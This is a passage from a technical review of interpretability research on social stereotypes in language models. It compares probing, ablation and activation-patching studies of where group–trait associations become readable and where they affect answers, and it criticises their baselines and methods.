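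| A stereotypical or anti-stereotypical statement | "The librarian is quiet" or "The librarian is loud" | Nothing, if each trait is stereotypical for some groups and not for others |

The condition in the last row matters. Suppose a dataset also contains "The wrestler is loud", which fits a stereotype, and "The wrestler is quiet", which goes against one. Let $g$ be +1 for the wrestler and –1 for the librarian, and let $t$ be +1 for "loud" and –1 for "quiet". The statement fits the stereotype when $g \times t = 1$, so a linear probe on averaged embeddings scores at chance, as it does with the negated reviews. If the dataset contains only librarians, though, the probe can classify the statements from the word "quiet" alone.

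We would therefore expect a low score at layer 0 for balanced statements like these. For "I'm a woman", a low score would be surprising with mean pooling but not with a last-token probe, because attention first has to move information about "woman" to the last token.

### Who the user is

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, probed for the attributes of a chatbot's user. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which the user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor), and another 500 that mention none of these. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages and trained a logistic regression for each attribute on the last token's residual stream at every layer.

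Each prompt that states the user's attributes also mentions someone who differs from the user. In one example, the user is a poor White woman with a rich neighbour. The prompt contains both "poor" and "rich", so counting words doesn't show which one describes the user. But "woman" is the only word about gender, so gender is still easy to predict. The probe therefore needs more context for attributes on which the two people differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report a word-count or layer 0 baseline that would show this.

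Their probes did very well at the best layer of each model:

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 of 40 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.990 |
| OLMo2-1B | 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 0.921 |

The paper also describes GPT-OSS 20B as having 24 layers, which would put its best layer at 0.54. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call all four best layers intermediate, although two are more than 80% of the way up their models. The scores are so close to 1 that many layers may be almost equally good, so the position of the best layer is weak evidence of where the attribute becomes readable.

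They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that gave only a name or an occupation. In Magistral, the gender probe separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989. The race probe did almost as well (0.984) on surnames most common among Black or White Americans. Across 50 occupations, the probes' inferred gender correlated closely with the actual share of women in each job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Inferred class correlated less closely with wages, at 0.40 to 0.70.

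This transfer is good evidence against memorisation. The probes learned gender from people who stated it, not from a list of jobs, so they can't have learned a label for "nanny" directly. The transfer is weaker evidence that the model works out the user's gender in its middle layers. Kozlowski and colleagues, whose work Bouchaud and Ramaciotti build on, showed that word vectors that ignore context already hold associations of this kind. The embedding of "nanny" may therefore point towards "woman" from the start, and later layers may only carry that association to the last token. Consistent with this, the share of women among people described as doing a job in a sample of OLMo's training text correlated at 0.795 with the gender that the probe inferred from the job.

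When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the gender direction to a model's activations and asked it to guess whether the user was called Luna or Max, its guesses shifted with the strength of the addition. The direction therefore affects at least some answers, but this result doesn't show at which layer the association began.

In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tried to predict writers' gender and age from product reviews and from posts on Facebook, Reddit and a fitness site. They trained small nonlinear probes on the averaged token vectors of RoBERTa and DeBERTa models, starting from layer 1. The difficulty varied widely by source. On the last layer of RoBERTa-large, the average F1 for gender was about 81% on Facebook posts by public figures but 57% on posts by members of Congress, who probably write more formally.

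Probes on higher layers tended to predict an author's gender and age slightly better, but the differences between layers were small compared with the variation between training runs. In one model, DeBERTa v3 base, lower layers often did better. As a control, Lauscher and colleagues also probed for whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and those scores depended much more on depth. They conclude that models spread information about an author's gender and age across many layers. This could be because an author's age shows in many weak cues, such as topics, slang and punctuation, and a probe can add up weak cues from single words at any layer.

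### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe stereotypes with the stereotype content model, which Fiske and colleagues introduced in 2002. It rates people and groups on warmth, or how well-meaning they seem, and competence, or how capable they seem of acting on their intentions. People tend to rate their own group high on both and stereotyped outsiders low on at least one. The model also covers impressions of individuals, which Deas and McKeown studied using probes that predict how warm and competent the writer of a prompt seems.

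They needed a large set of labelled prompts, so they had each model write its own. They took 131 words for high or low warmth and 104 for high or low competence, and asked for messages from a user with a single trait or a combination from the two lists, such as "friendly and meticulous". Taking ten samples for every trait and combination produced 274,830 prompts per model. Each prompt is labelled with the trait or traits in its instruction. For a caring but unintelligent user, for example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a message that begins "hey i dont no alot bout computors".

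Deas and McKeown probed every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In all three models, F1 rose quickly, peaked before or around the midpoint, and then slowly declined. Peak scores were 0.75–0.90 for warmth and 0.75–0.85 for competence. They also trained bag-of-words classifiers on the same prompts, and the probes scored higher than these classifiers at most layers.

The bag-of-words classifiers' F1 scores were nearly 20% higher for warmth than for competence. Deas and McKeown suggest that warmth is often clear from word choice, while competence is expressed more through style. If so, competence is the better label for testing whether deeper layers add information that words alone don't provide.

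The labels seem reasonable to people. Four annotators judged which of two messages showed more warmth or competence. Their agreement with the original traits, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, where 1 is perfect agreement. The probes were more accurate than the models' own reports. When the supposed user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models' answers matched the trait only 48% to 57% of the time, because they were nearly always flattering. Asking about the author of a quoted text raised this to between 60% and 81%.

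But the model the researchers probed had also written the prompts. A high score could mean that the model has an impression of the writer, or that it has a recognisable way of imitating an incompetent one. The same traits also appear in many prompts, so unless all the prompts for one trait fell in the same cross-validation fold, the probes could have learned how the model typically portrays each trait.

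A test on texts by real people helps with the first problem. Deas and McKeown applied the probes for Llama-3.1-8B to pairs of texts with the same content, one in African American Language and one in the English typical of White Americans. The probes predicted much lower competence and slightly lower warmth for the African American version. This comes closer to a stereotype than anything in the training prompts because it links a trait to a way of speaking that people associate with a group. Part of the effect may still come from spelling and informal words. The model's "incompetent" prompts contained more informal language, so the probe may have learned to treat any casual text as a sign of incompetence.

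In real conversations, all three models also hedged more when the probe rated the user's first message as less competent. This is a correlation, and the wording of the message could have caused both the rating and the hedging.

### Labels from the model's own answers

Instead of asking people which statements are stereotypical, researchers can take the model's own preferences as labels. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, wanted to find preferences between social groups in models that refuse to state them. They first trained probes on harmless questions, such as which of "sad" and "happy" is more positive. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the vectors of the two words, the probe estimates the probability $p$ that the model prefers the first from

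$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot (h_a - h_b)$$

For seven of the thirteen models, Tang and colleagues used the model's own answers to label the words. The other six models couldn't answer reliably enough, so the researchers chose those labels themselves. Accuracy averaged 95% in layers between 30% and 60% of depth and 84% in the other layers. The best layer was at 49% of depth on average.

Tang and colleagues then applied the probes at the middle layer of each model to pairs of countries, religions, political views and job titles. In Mistral, for example, the probe ranked the European country above the African one in 65.6% of pairs. However, the researchers had compared layers only on emotions, moral and immoral actions, and numbers. That comparison was a reasonable guide for choosing a layer, but it doesn't show that preferences between groups are most readable in the middle.

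In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-2-Chat 7B unfinished sentences such as "The violence was carried out by a" and recorded the probability of each religious group as the next word. They then trained a nonlinear probe at each of the model's 32 layers to predict these probabilities from the MLP output at the last token. They repeated this for nine attributes, including age, race and physical appearance, with 1,000 sentences for each.

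F1 tended to rise with depth, though it fluctuated and usually dipped in the last two layers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the middle and deeper MLP layers hold most of the stereotype associations. But the label is the model's next word, which the model calculates from its final vector, so scores should rise towards the output whatever the sentence is about. A probe for the next word of a recipe would probably show a similar rise. The curve is better evidence of where the model settles on an answer than of where it first links violence to a religion.

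The rise is also smaller than the conclusion suggests. For physical appearance, the nine best layers were all between 19 and 30, with an average F1 of 0.92. The average over all 32 layers was 0.85, so the other 23 layers must have averaged about 0.82. Single words could explain much of that score, since each concept, such as "violence", appeared in ten sentences. If some of those sentences were in the training set and others in the validation set, a probe could learn which group the model usually names after that word. The race probes averaged only 0.39, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the larger number of groups and the uneven labels. Differences in score between attributes are therefore weak evidence of which stereotype is stronger.

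They also used the probes to change the model's behaviour. During each answer, they adjusted the MLP outputs in the nine best layers until the probes predicted every group with about equal probability. On a set of questions about social groups, this reduced the model's average bias scores by 80% to 84%. The model's answers evidently depend on those layers, but earlier layers may have supplied the association.

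Another way to locate bias is to count neurons. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds most of a model's bias neurons in layers 31 and 32, at the very top, and interprets this as a sign that the top layers process more complex concepts. A probe can still detect a social group at layer 10, because it may need only a few neurons to do so.

### A stereotype probe that needs only embeddings

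A thesis by Alex D'Souza at the University of California, Davis, gives the clearest case of stereotypes being readable in the early layers. It uses StereoSet, a benchmark of statements about gender, profession, race and religion. The versions of an item differ by one word in about half of the items and by a whole sentence in the rest. One of the single-word items begins "The Hispanic is usually" and continues with "dirty" as the stereotype, "clean" as the anti-stereotype or "paper" as an unrelated word.

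D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, paired 4,229 stereotypical texts with their anti-stereotypical counterparts. A nonlinear probe with two hidden layers received the activations for both texts in random order and predicted which was the stereotype, so guessing would score 50%. The activations came from every attention head in every layer and were max-pooled over the tokens, which gave 9,216 numbers per text in GPT-2 Small. Accuracy was about 73% in GPT-2 Small and 80% in Llama 3.2 1B.

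D'Souza then trained a probe on nothing but GPT-2 Small's averaged token embeddings. It reached 73.4%, about the same as the probe on all twelve layers of attention:

| Category | Token embeddings | Position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 78.0% | 50.6% |
| Profession | 71.1% | 52.8% |
| Gender | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Religion | 63.4% | 51.2% |
| Overall | 73.4% | 52.3% |

The two probes used different pooling rules, and 73.4% is the highest validation accuracy, which may slightly overstate how well the embeddings perform. Still, there is no sign that attention made the stereotypes easier to recognise. D'Souza adds that in side experiments single layers did about as well as all layers combined, which suggests that accuracy changes fairly little with depth. The thesis gives no embedding result for Llama 3.2 1B, so it is unclear whether that model's 80% reflects any gain from context.

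### How "dirty" and "clean" give the answer away

At layer 0, the vector for "dirty" can't show that the sentence applies the word to a Hispanic person. To see how a probe could succeed anyway, suppose that two sentences have $n$ tokens each and differ only in the last word. Let $c$ be the sum of the embeddings they share, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the embeddings of the two last words. A linear probe with weights $u$ for the first sentence and $v$ for the second computes

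$$u \cdot \frac{c + e_1}{n} + v \cdot \frac{c + e_2}{n} + b$$

Because both orders are equally common, the best choice is $v = -u$ and $b = 0$, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\, u \cdot (e_1 - e_2)$$

The shared part, including "Hispanic", cancels out, so the probe can only compare "dirty" with "clean". It has to learn which kinds of words tend to be the stereotype, whatever the group. One likely pattern is that stereotypes are often insulting. If the stereotype were the less pleasant word in 73 out of 100 pairs, a probe that always picked the less pleasant word would score 73% without any information about groups.

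D'Souza's probe is nonlinear, so if it is large enough, it can learn that the combination of "Hispanic" and "dirty" is usually labelled a stereotype. The average embedding of a sentence still contains traces of both words. In that case the probe would have learned the association from StereoSet's labels, and its success wouldn't show that GPT-2 encodes it too. The thesis doesn't mention keeping the test set's trait words out of the training set, so the probe may also have seen some of them in training.

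D'Souza concludes that the model "inherits bias from the encodings", but the result supports only the narrower claim that embeddings hold enough information about words to predict many of StereoSet's labels. The stronger claim could be tested by pairing two groups, such as the librarian and the wrestler, with the same two traits, so that each trait is the stereotype half of the time. A linear probe on the embeddings would then have to score 50%, and any rise above that in later layers would have to come from combining the group with the trait.

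### Removing the neurons that the probe used

D'Souza also tested whether GPT-2's own preferences depend on the activations that the probes picked out. The first attempt didn't use a probe. It looked for neurons and embedding entries that were much more active for the stereotypical word than for the anti-stereotypical and unrelated ones. Some of these ratios exceeded 700,000, but a ratio can become enormous simply because its denominator is close to zero. D'Souza switched off the top 100 from the embeddings, the attention heads and the MLPs, one at a time. On average, this changed the likelihood of the stereotypical word by 0.03% or less, and in 41% to 51% of cases the stereotype became more likely. (The largest reduction is 0.71% in the table of results but 2.38% in the text.)

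The second attempt started from the attention probe. D'Souza estimated each neuron's contribution with Shapley values, which average how much a neuron adds to the probe's accuracy across many random combinations with other neurons. Setting the top 5% of neurons to zero in the probe's input reduced its accuracy to 50%, so the trained probe relied on them. A new probe trained on the remaining 95% might still have done well.

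When D'Souza switched off the highest-ranked neurons inside the models themselves, very little happened. StereoSet's bias score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotypical text a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 means no overall preference:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55.97 | 55.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.22 | 57.68 |

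The change in GPT-2 Small amounts to about five of the 4,229 items, if each counts equally. On the items where only one word changes, its score fell from 61.78 to 61.68.

D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. If many neurons contribute to the same direction in the residual stream, removing a few hundred leaves most of it intact, and the embeddings still carry their own signal past the attention layers. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the model's preference for one sentence over the other depends on different neurons from the ones the probe identified. The probe learned to tell StereoSet's stereotypes from its anti-stereotypes, and the neurons that help with this may just distinguish "dirty" from "clean". On the items where a whole sentence changes, GPT-2 Small scored 50.16 before any intervention, so there was almost no overall preference to remove.

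### Which targets support the claim about early layers

The studies differ in almost every choice that can shape a depth profile:

| Study | Label | Models and site | Comparison | Depth profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauscher and colleagues | Author's gender or age | RoBERTa and DeBERTa, mean of all tokens | Grammatical acceptability | Slightly better in higher layers, with exceptions |
| Tang and colleagues | The more positive of two harmless words | Thirteen models, vectors of the two words | Other classifiers on the same vectors | Best at 30–60% of depth |
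| Deas and McKeown | Writer's warmth or competence | Two Llama models and OLMo-2, MLP activations | Bag of words | Peak before or around the midpoint |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | User's stated gender, race or class | Four models, residual stream at the last token | No word baseline | Best layers at 46–83% of depth |
| Xiao and colleagues | Group that the model would name next | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MLP output at the last token | No word baseline | Rises with depth, usually dips in the last two layers |
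| D'Souza | Which of two texts is the stereotype | GPT-2 Small, attention outputs of all layers | Token embeddings | No gain over the embeddings |

Huang and colleagues report an extreme case in which their "social" probes did best at layer 2 of a Llama model and layer 79 of a Qwen model, both with 80 layers. They suggest that models encode social stereotypes through different mechanisms from other biases. But their labels only mark whether a prompt opens with advice to trust or distrust demographic information, and recognising that wording has little to do with where a model represents a stereotype.

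The claim that early layers give poor results has the least support for stated attributes, because the embedding of "woman" already identifies the group. If a last-token probe fails on these attributes in the early layers, the likely reason is that information about the word hasn't reached the last position. A model needs context to track whether "rich" describes the user or the neighbour, but the published results don't separate this from the easier cases. Names and occupations are similar to stated attributes, since much of what they suggest about a person could come straight from their embeddings.

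The best support so far comes from probes for impressions of the writer, especially how competent the writer seems. Deas and McKeown's probes beat a bag-of-words baseline at most depths and peaked around the middle layers. The baseline results also show that some of the information is available from the words without any context, so early layers do hold some information about how competent a writer seems.

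Stereotypical statements should give the strongest support, because the label depends on how a group and a trait are combined. The results conflict, however. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found a peak near the middle for stereotype-consistent answers, while D'Souza's probe did as well on embeddings as on attention outputs. The two studies used different models, texts and probes, so depth alone can't explain the difference. If a linear probe on a new dataset already scores well above chance at layer 0, a good score in the middle layers doesn't by itself show that the model has combined the group with the trait.

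## Where stereotypes affect the model's answer

Even if a probe detects a link between a group and a trait, the model may not use that link when it answers. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. The layers where these changes affect the answer often differ from those where probes detect the link.

### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to determine whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help the networks find the right answer. Probes still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on a mixture of tenses.

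Much of this information came from the networks' ready-made initial word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, the networks classified pairs of strings by whether they began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained a "c" at a random position. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it well above chance.

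These networks were older and simpler than today's language models. Language models learn to predict every kind of word, so almost any property is useful for some prediction. The useful question for a language model is whether a property affects a particular answer.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT by removing a property and checking whether the model could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for the property and then deleted the direction $w$ that it used:

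$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, removing the direction $w$ from $h$ leaves $(0, 4)$, which the classifier can't use to predict the property. A new classifier might find the property in another direction, so they repeated the process until no classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

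BERT could see the word it had to predict and got about 94% right before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

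Probes easily detected the start of a phrase, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

The layers where information was easiest to read also differed from the layers where BERT used it most. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, the word's part of speech was easiest to read in the last layers, but removing it hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. When the word was visible, its part of speech was readable at every layer, and removing it hurt predictions most at layer 11.

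Later layers can also recover information that an experiment removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. If removing a property early has little effect, later layers may have recovered it.

### Ablation and patching

D'Souza's and Henry's experiments used ablation, which means removing part of a model's activations. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but this can create a state that the model never normally enters. If an entry always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, setting it to zero might change the answer just because the value is so unusual. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists alternatives that replace the activation with its average value, a random value or a value from another text. Ablation can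 also miss a component's effect if other components have the same function, as D'Souza suggested for the neurons in GPT-2 Small.

Busigin and Pinter's method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain, it also goes by names such as causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

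1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the output of the third run shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Researchers usually measure the shift with the logits, the scores the model gives to words before softmax turns them into probabilities. They then repeat the third run for other layers and positions.

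Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes an experiment on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. In one prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John gives the bag to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". In the other, Mary gives the bag away and the answer is "John". In early layers, patching the activations at the giver's name from one prompt into the other switches the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token. The experiment shows where the model holds the information that distinguishes the prompts, but not where it computes the answer.

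Patching every component this way takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each activation would change the result. Following Nanda's terms, the run that supplies the activations is "clean" and the run that receives them is "corrupted". If $a$ is an activation and $m$ is a measure of the answer, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", then

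$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot \left(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

with the gradient taken from the corrupted run. For example, if $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of an entry, and the entry is 4 units higher in the clean run, the estimated effect is 2. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda estimates that for every attention head and position in GPT-2 XL, with a prompt of 100 tokens, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one by one.

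### Readable in the middle, influential at the end

Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared probing with attribution patching in the same models. They used MBBQ, a set of questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about six social categories, including age and disability. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Llama-3.1-8B chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was struggling with the app, the model answered correctly in three languages but still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

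The probes used texts that contained this extra evidence, with either the factual answer ("grandson") or the stereotype-consistent one ("grandfather") added. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on the average of all token vectors in a text to tell the two versions apart.

| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Macro-F1 at peak | Peak of estimated influence | Distance between peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
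| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Layer 15 | 0.845 | Final layer | 53% of depth |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layers 21–23 | 0.894 | Final layer | 36% of depth |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Layers 21–23 | 0.899 | Final layer | 48% of depth |

Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 0.5. In all three models, the real probes rose above them only from about layer 8.

Word counts alone should not solve this task. The two versions of a text share the same context and question, so only the answer differs. MBBQ is based on an English benchmark, BBQ, that asks about each situation in two opposite ways. If the grandson was struggling, the answers are:

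| Question | Factual answer | Stereotype-consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who was not comfortable using the phone? | Grandson | Grandfather |
| Who was comfortable using the phone? | Grandfather | Grandson |

If both questions are equally common, "grandfather" is the factual answer half the time. The label depends on how the answer combines with "not", as in the negated reviews, so a linear probe on averaged embeddings would score at chance. The low early scores fit this. They support the claim that early layers haven't combined the relevant information, and D'Souza's result on StereoSet is weaker support because embeddings were enough there.

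But the probe may not be detecting a stereotype. The factual answer always agrees with the text and the stereotype-consistent one always contradicts it, so a probe could succeed by recognising wrong answers. A useful control would be a similar set of questions about two people from the same group, such as Anna and Beth. If the curve looked the same, it would show where the model compares an answer with the text. Reliance on this comparison could also explain the results for OLMo-7B, which was trained mostly on English. Its best average score was 0.757 in English but only 0.556 in the other three languages, where it may struggle to understand the text.

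Tumurchuluun and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate each layer's effect on the logit of the correct option minus that of its strongest competitor. They compared texts with and without the deciding evidence, and also compared answers that go against the stereotype with answers that fit it. In Llama, the average size of the estimated effect was 0.394 at the final layer and 0.237 across all layers. In the stereotype comparison, the effects in late layers were consistently negative, which the researchers interpret as those layers moving the prediction away from the stereotype.

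Probe performance and estimated influence peak at layers far apart, but in Llama they start to rise at similar depths. The probes beat the shuffled controls from about layer 8, and the estimated influence becomes detectable at layer 11. The evidence therefore doesn't show that this information goes unused for half the model's layers.

### Does the estimate favour late layers?

We may learn little about stereotypes from a peak at the final layer. After that layer, the model only normalises the last token's vector and compares it with the vocabulary. Copying this vector from the clean run must therefore reproduce the clean answer exactly, whether the question is about grandfathers or the Colosseum. Nanda makes the same point about the experiment with John and Mary. If researchers patch only the last token, we would expect the largest effect near the output on almost any task.

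If they patch every token instead, all later layers receive the same input as in the clean run, so the model gives the clean answer whichever layer they patch. The exact effect is therefore the same at every layer, and any rise in the estimated curve would come from errors in the estimate. Tumurchuluun and colleagues' formula doesn't specify which tokens it covers, but neither version would make the final layer a special site for stereotypes.

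The gradient can add a bias of its own. Suppose a neuron in a late layer computes $\max(0, x)$, and its output adds directly to $m$. In the corrupted run $x = -1$, and in the clean run $x = 3$:

| Where the researcher patches | Corrupted value | Clean value | Slope in corrupted run | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the neuron | –1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After the neuron | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

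The estimate makes it look as if the influence begins after the neuron, although patching before the neuron has the same effect as patching after it. The estimate can also overstate the effect. If $x$ falls from 1 to –3, the estimate before the neuron is –4, but the exact effect is only –1.

An early layer has many more nonlinear steps ahead of it than a late one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from these later steps and not from the component that researchers patch. To reduce it, they add a term for the curvature of $m$. If $\delta$ is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, and the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes, the corrected estimate is

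$$\nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

Other tests also found that gradient estimates can be inaccurate. *AtP* (2024) found that the gradient can miss important components when an attention weight is close to its maximum or minimum, because a small change then has almost no effect. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large. Nanda found that the approximation works decently for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the whole residual stream, which Tumurchuluun and colleagues measured.

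Averaging over more questions may not help, because *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that the errors in a component's estimated effect tend to be similar across prompts of the same task. The paper proposes measuring some effects exactly and using them to correct the estimates of the rest. Patching each layer of Llama-3.1-8B once would take only 32 extra runs per question, so checking a sample of questions this way would be practical. Until someone does, the distance of 36% to 53% between the peaks is weak evidence of a delay between representing a stereotype and using it.

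### Removing one feature at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also ran ablations, which don't depend on a gradient. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. For each social category, layer and site, they kept the three features that best distinguished the stereotype-consistent answer from the alternative.

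Of the 139 Llama features with available descriptions, 123 matched the right category. Many, such as features for pronouns, body weight or old age, seem to represent the group rather than a stereotype about it.

The researchers then set single features to zero and measured bias on a different benchmark, SHADES. They used four sets of autoencoders, two of them for the same Llama model:

| Autoencoders | Model | Features tested | Average change in bias | Share of effects that reduced bias | Significant reductions |
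|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 535 | –0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 744 | –0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | 702 | –0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | 499 | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of cases, so only the Llama-Scope result is clearly higher. The direction of the effect also varied. For disability, removing features increased bias by 0.280 on average with Llama-Scope but reduced it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. A feature that is more active for a stereotype may strengthen it, weaken it or only detect the group.

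The difference between the two Llama sets may come from their autoencoders. Llama-Scope represents each activation with 50 active features and Llama-Multi with about 10,800, so removing one feature would usually change the activation much less in Llama-Multi. Rebuilding an activation from features also introduces errors, which may account for some of the measured change unless the baseline includes the same rebuilding step.

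A feature's depth didn't predict whether removing it would increase or reduce bias. Effects were, if anything, slightly larger in earlier layers, but the correlations between depth and effect size were weak (–0.12 and –0.19 for two groups of Llama-Scope features). These results don't support the idea that interventions work best near the output.

### Changing the meaning of "black"

Some interventions work better in early layers. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the extra training meant to make a model helpful and safe. In explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that "black" is related to things such as a revolver. In implicit prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

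In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model should score about 50%, bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model scored only 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours. To test this, they had the 8-billion-parameter models say whether a masked word refers to race or colour. They replaced the activations of the masked word with those of "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Averaged over all layers, "colour" gained 0.188 more than "race" in the aligned model, while the difference was close to zero (–0.022) in the unaligned model. With activations from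 the names, the aligned model shifted towards "race" by 0.345. The aligned model can therefore represent race, but tends not to when the words are ambiguous.

The researchers then saved the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them at the same words in the implicit prompts. This reduced bias in the aligned 8-billion-parameter model from 97.3% to 71.2%. They attribute this to the model recognising race, which triggers its safety training.

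The effect depended on the layers. They replaced activations in ten consecutive layers at a time, starting with layers 1–10 and ending with layers 23–32. Layers 5–14 were among the most effective:

| Association with "black" | Bias before | Bias with race activations in layers 5–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative words | 100% | 75.0% |
| Guilt | 100% | 82.5% |
| Weapons | 90% | 70.0% |

The most effective injection lowered bias for weapons to 57.5%, while replacing activations after layer 18 had little or no effect. Each figure comes from only 40 prompts, so the exact best window of layers is uncertain. Inserting activations from an unrelated phrase would help check whether the effect comes from the injected content or just from the disruption.

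The experiment by Sun and colleagues shows most directly that the early representation of an ambiguous word can change the final answer. It doesn't show that racial stereotypes form in layers 5 to 14, because Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever caused it. If the model treats "black" as a colour, for example, it may match the word with "revolver" because many revolvers are black.

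A second intervention fine-tuned the model's weights on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" refer to race. Updating layers 1–20 reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.3%, and updating layers 21–32 reduced it to 58.7%. The comparison favours the early group because it has 20 layers and the later group has only 12. Updating the later layers still clearly changed the answer, even though inserting race activations there did almost nothing.

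The difference probably comes from which tokens each method affects. The inserted activations change only the vectors of "black" and "white". After layer 18, the relevant information may already have moved from these words to other tokens, as information about the giver's name moves to the final token in Nanda's example. Fine-tuning changes how a layer processes every token, including the last one.

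### Attention to stereotypes and probe scores

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between probe scores and attention. They asked models multiple-choice questions with a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical option and an option such as "cannot be determined". In some runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought).

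For each attention head, they compared the attention to the stereotypical word, $A_s$, with the attention to the anti-stereotypical word, $A_a$. Each token in the prompt contributes

$$(A_s + A_a)\,\log\frac{A_s}{A_a}$$

to the head's score. If a token gives 0.3 of its attention to "dominant" and 0.1 to "submissive", and "dominant" is the stereotype, it contributes $0.4 \times \log 3$, or about 0.44. Equal attention contributes zero.

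They then trained small nonlinear probes to predict which type of option the model had chosen. For each model, they picked two layers with high attention scores, one with a low score and one chosen at random. They found that the probes did well in both high-attention and low-attention layers, and concluded that information about gender bias is present throughout the residual stream.

Their results on StereoSet without chain-of-thought suggest that depth may matter more than attention:

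| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Attention to stereotypes | Probe accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
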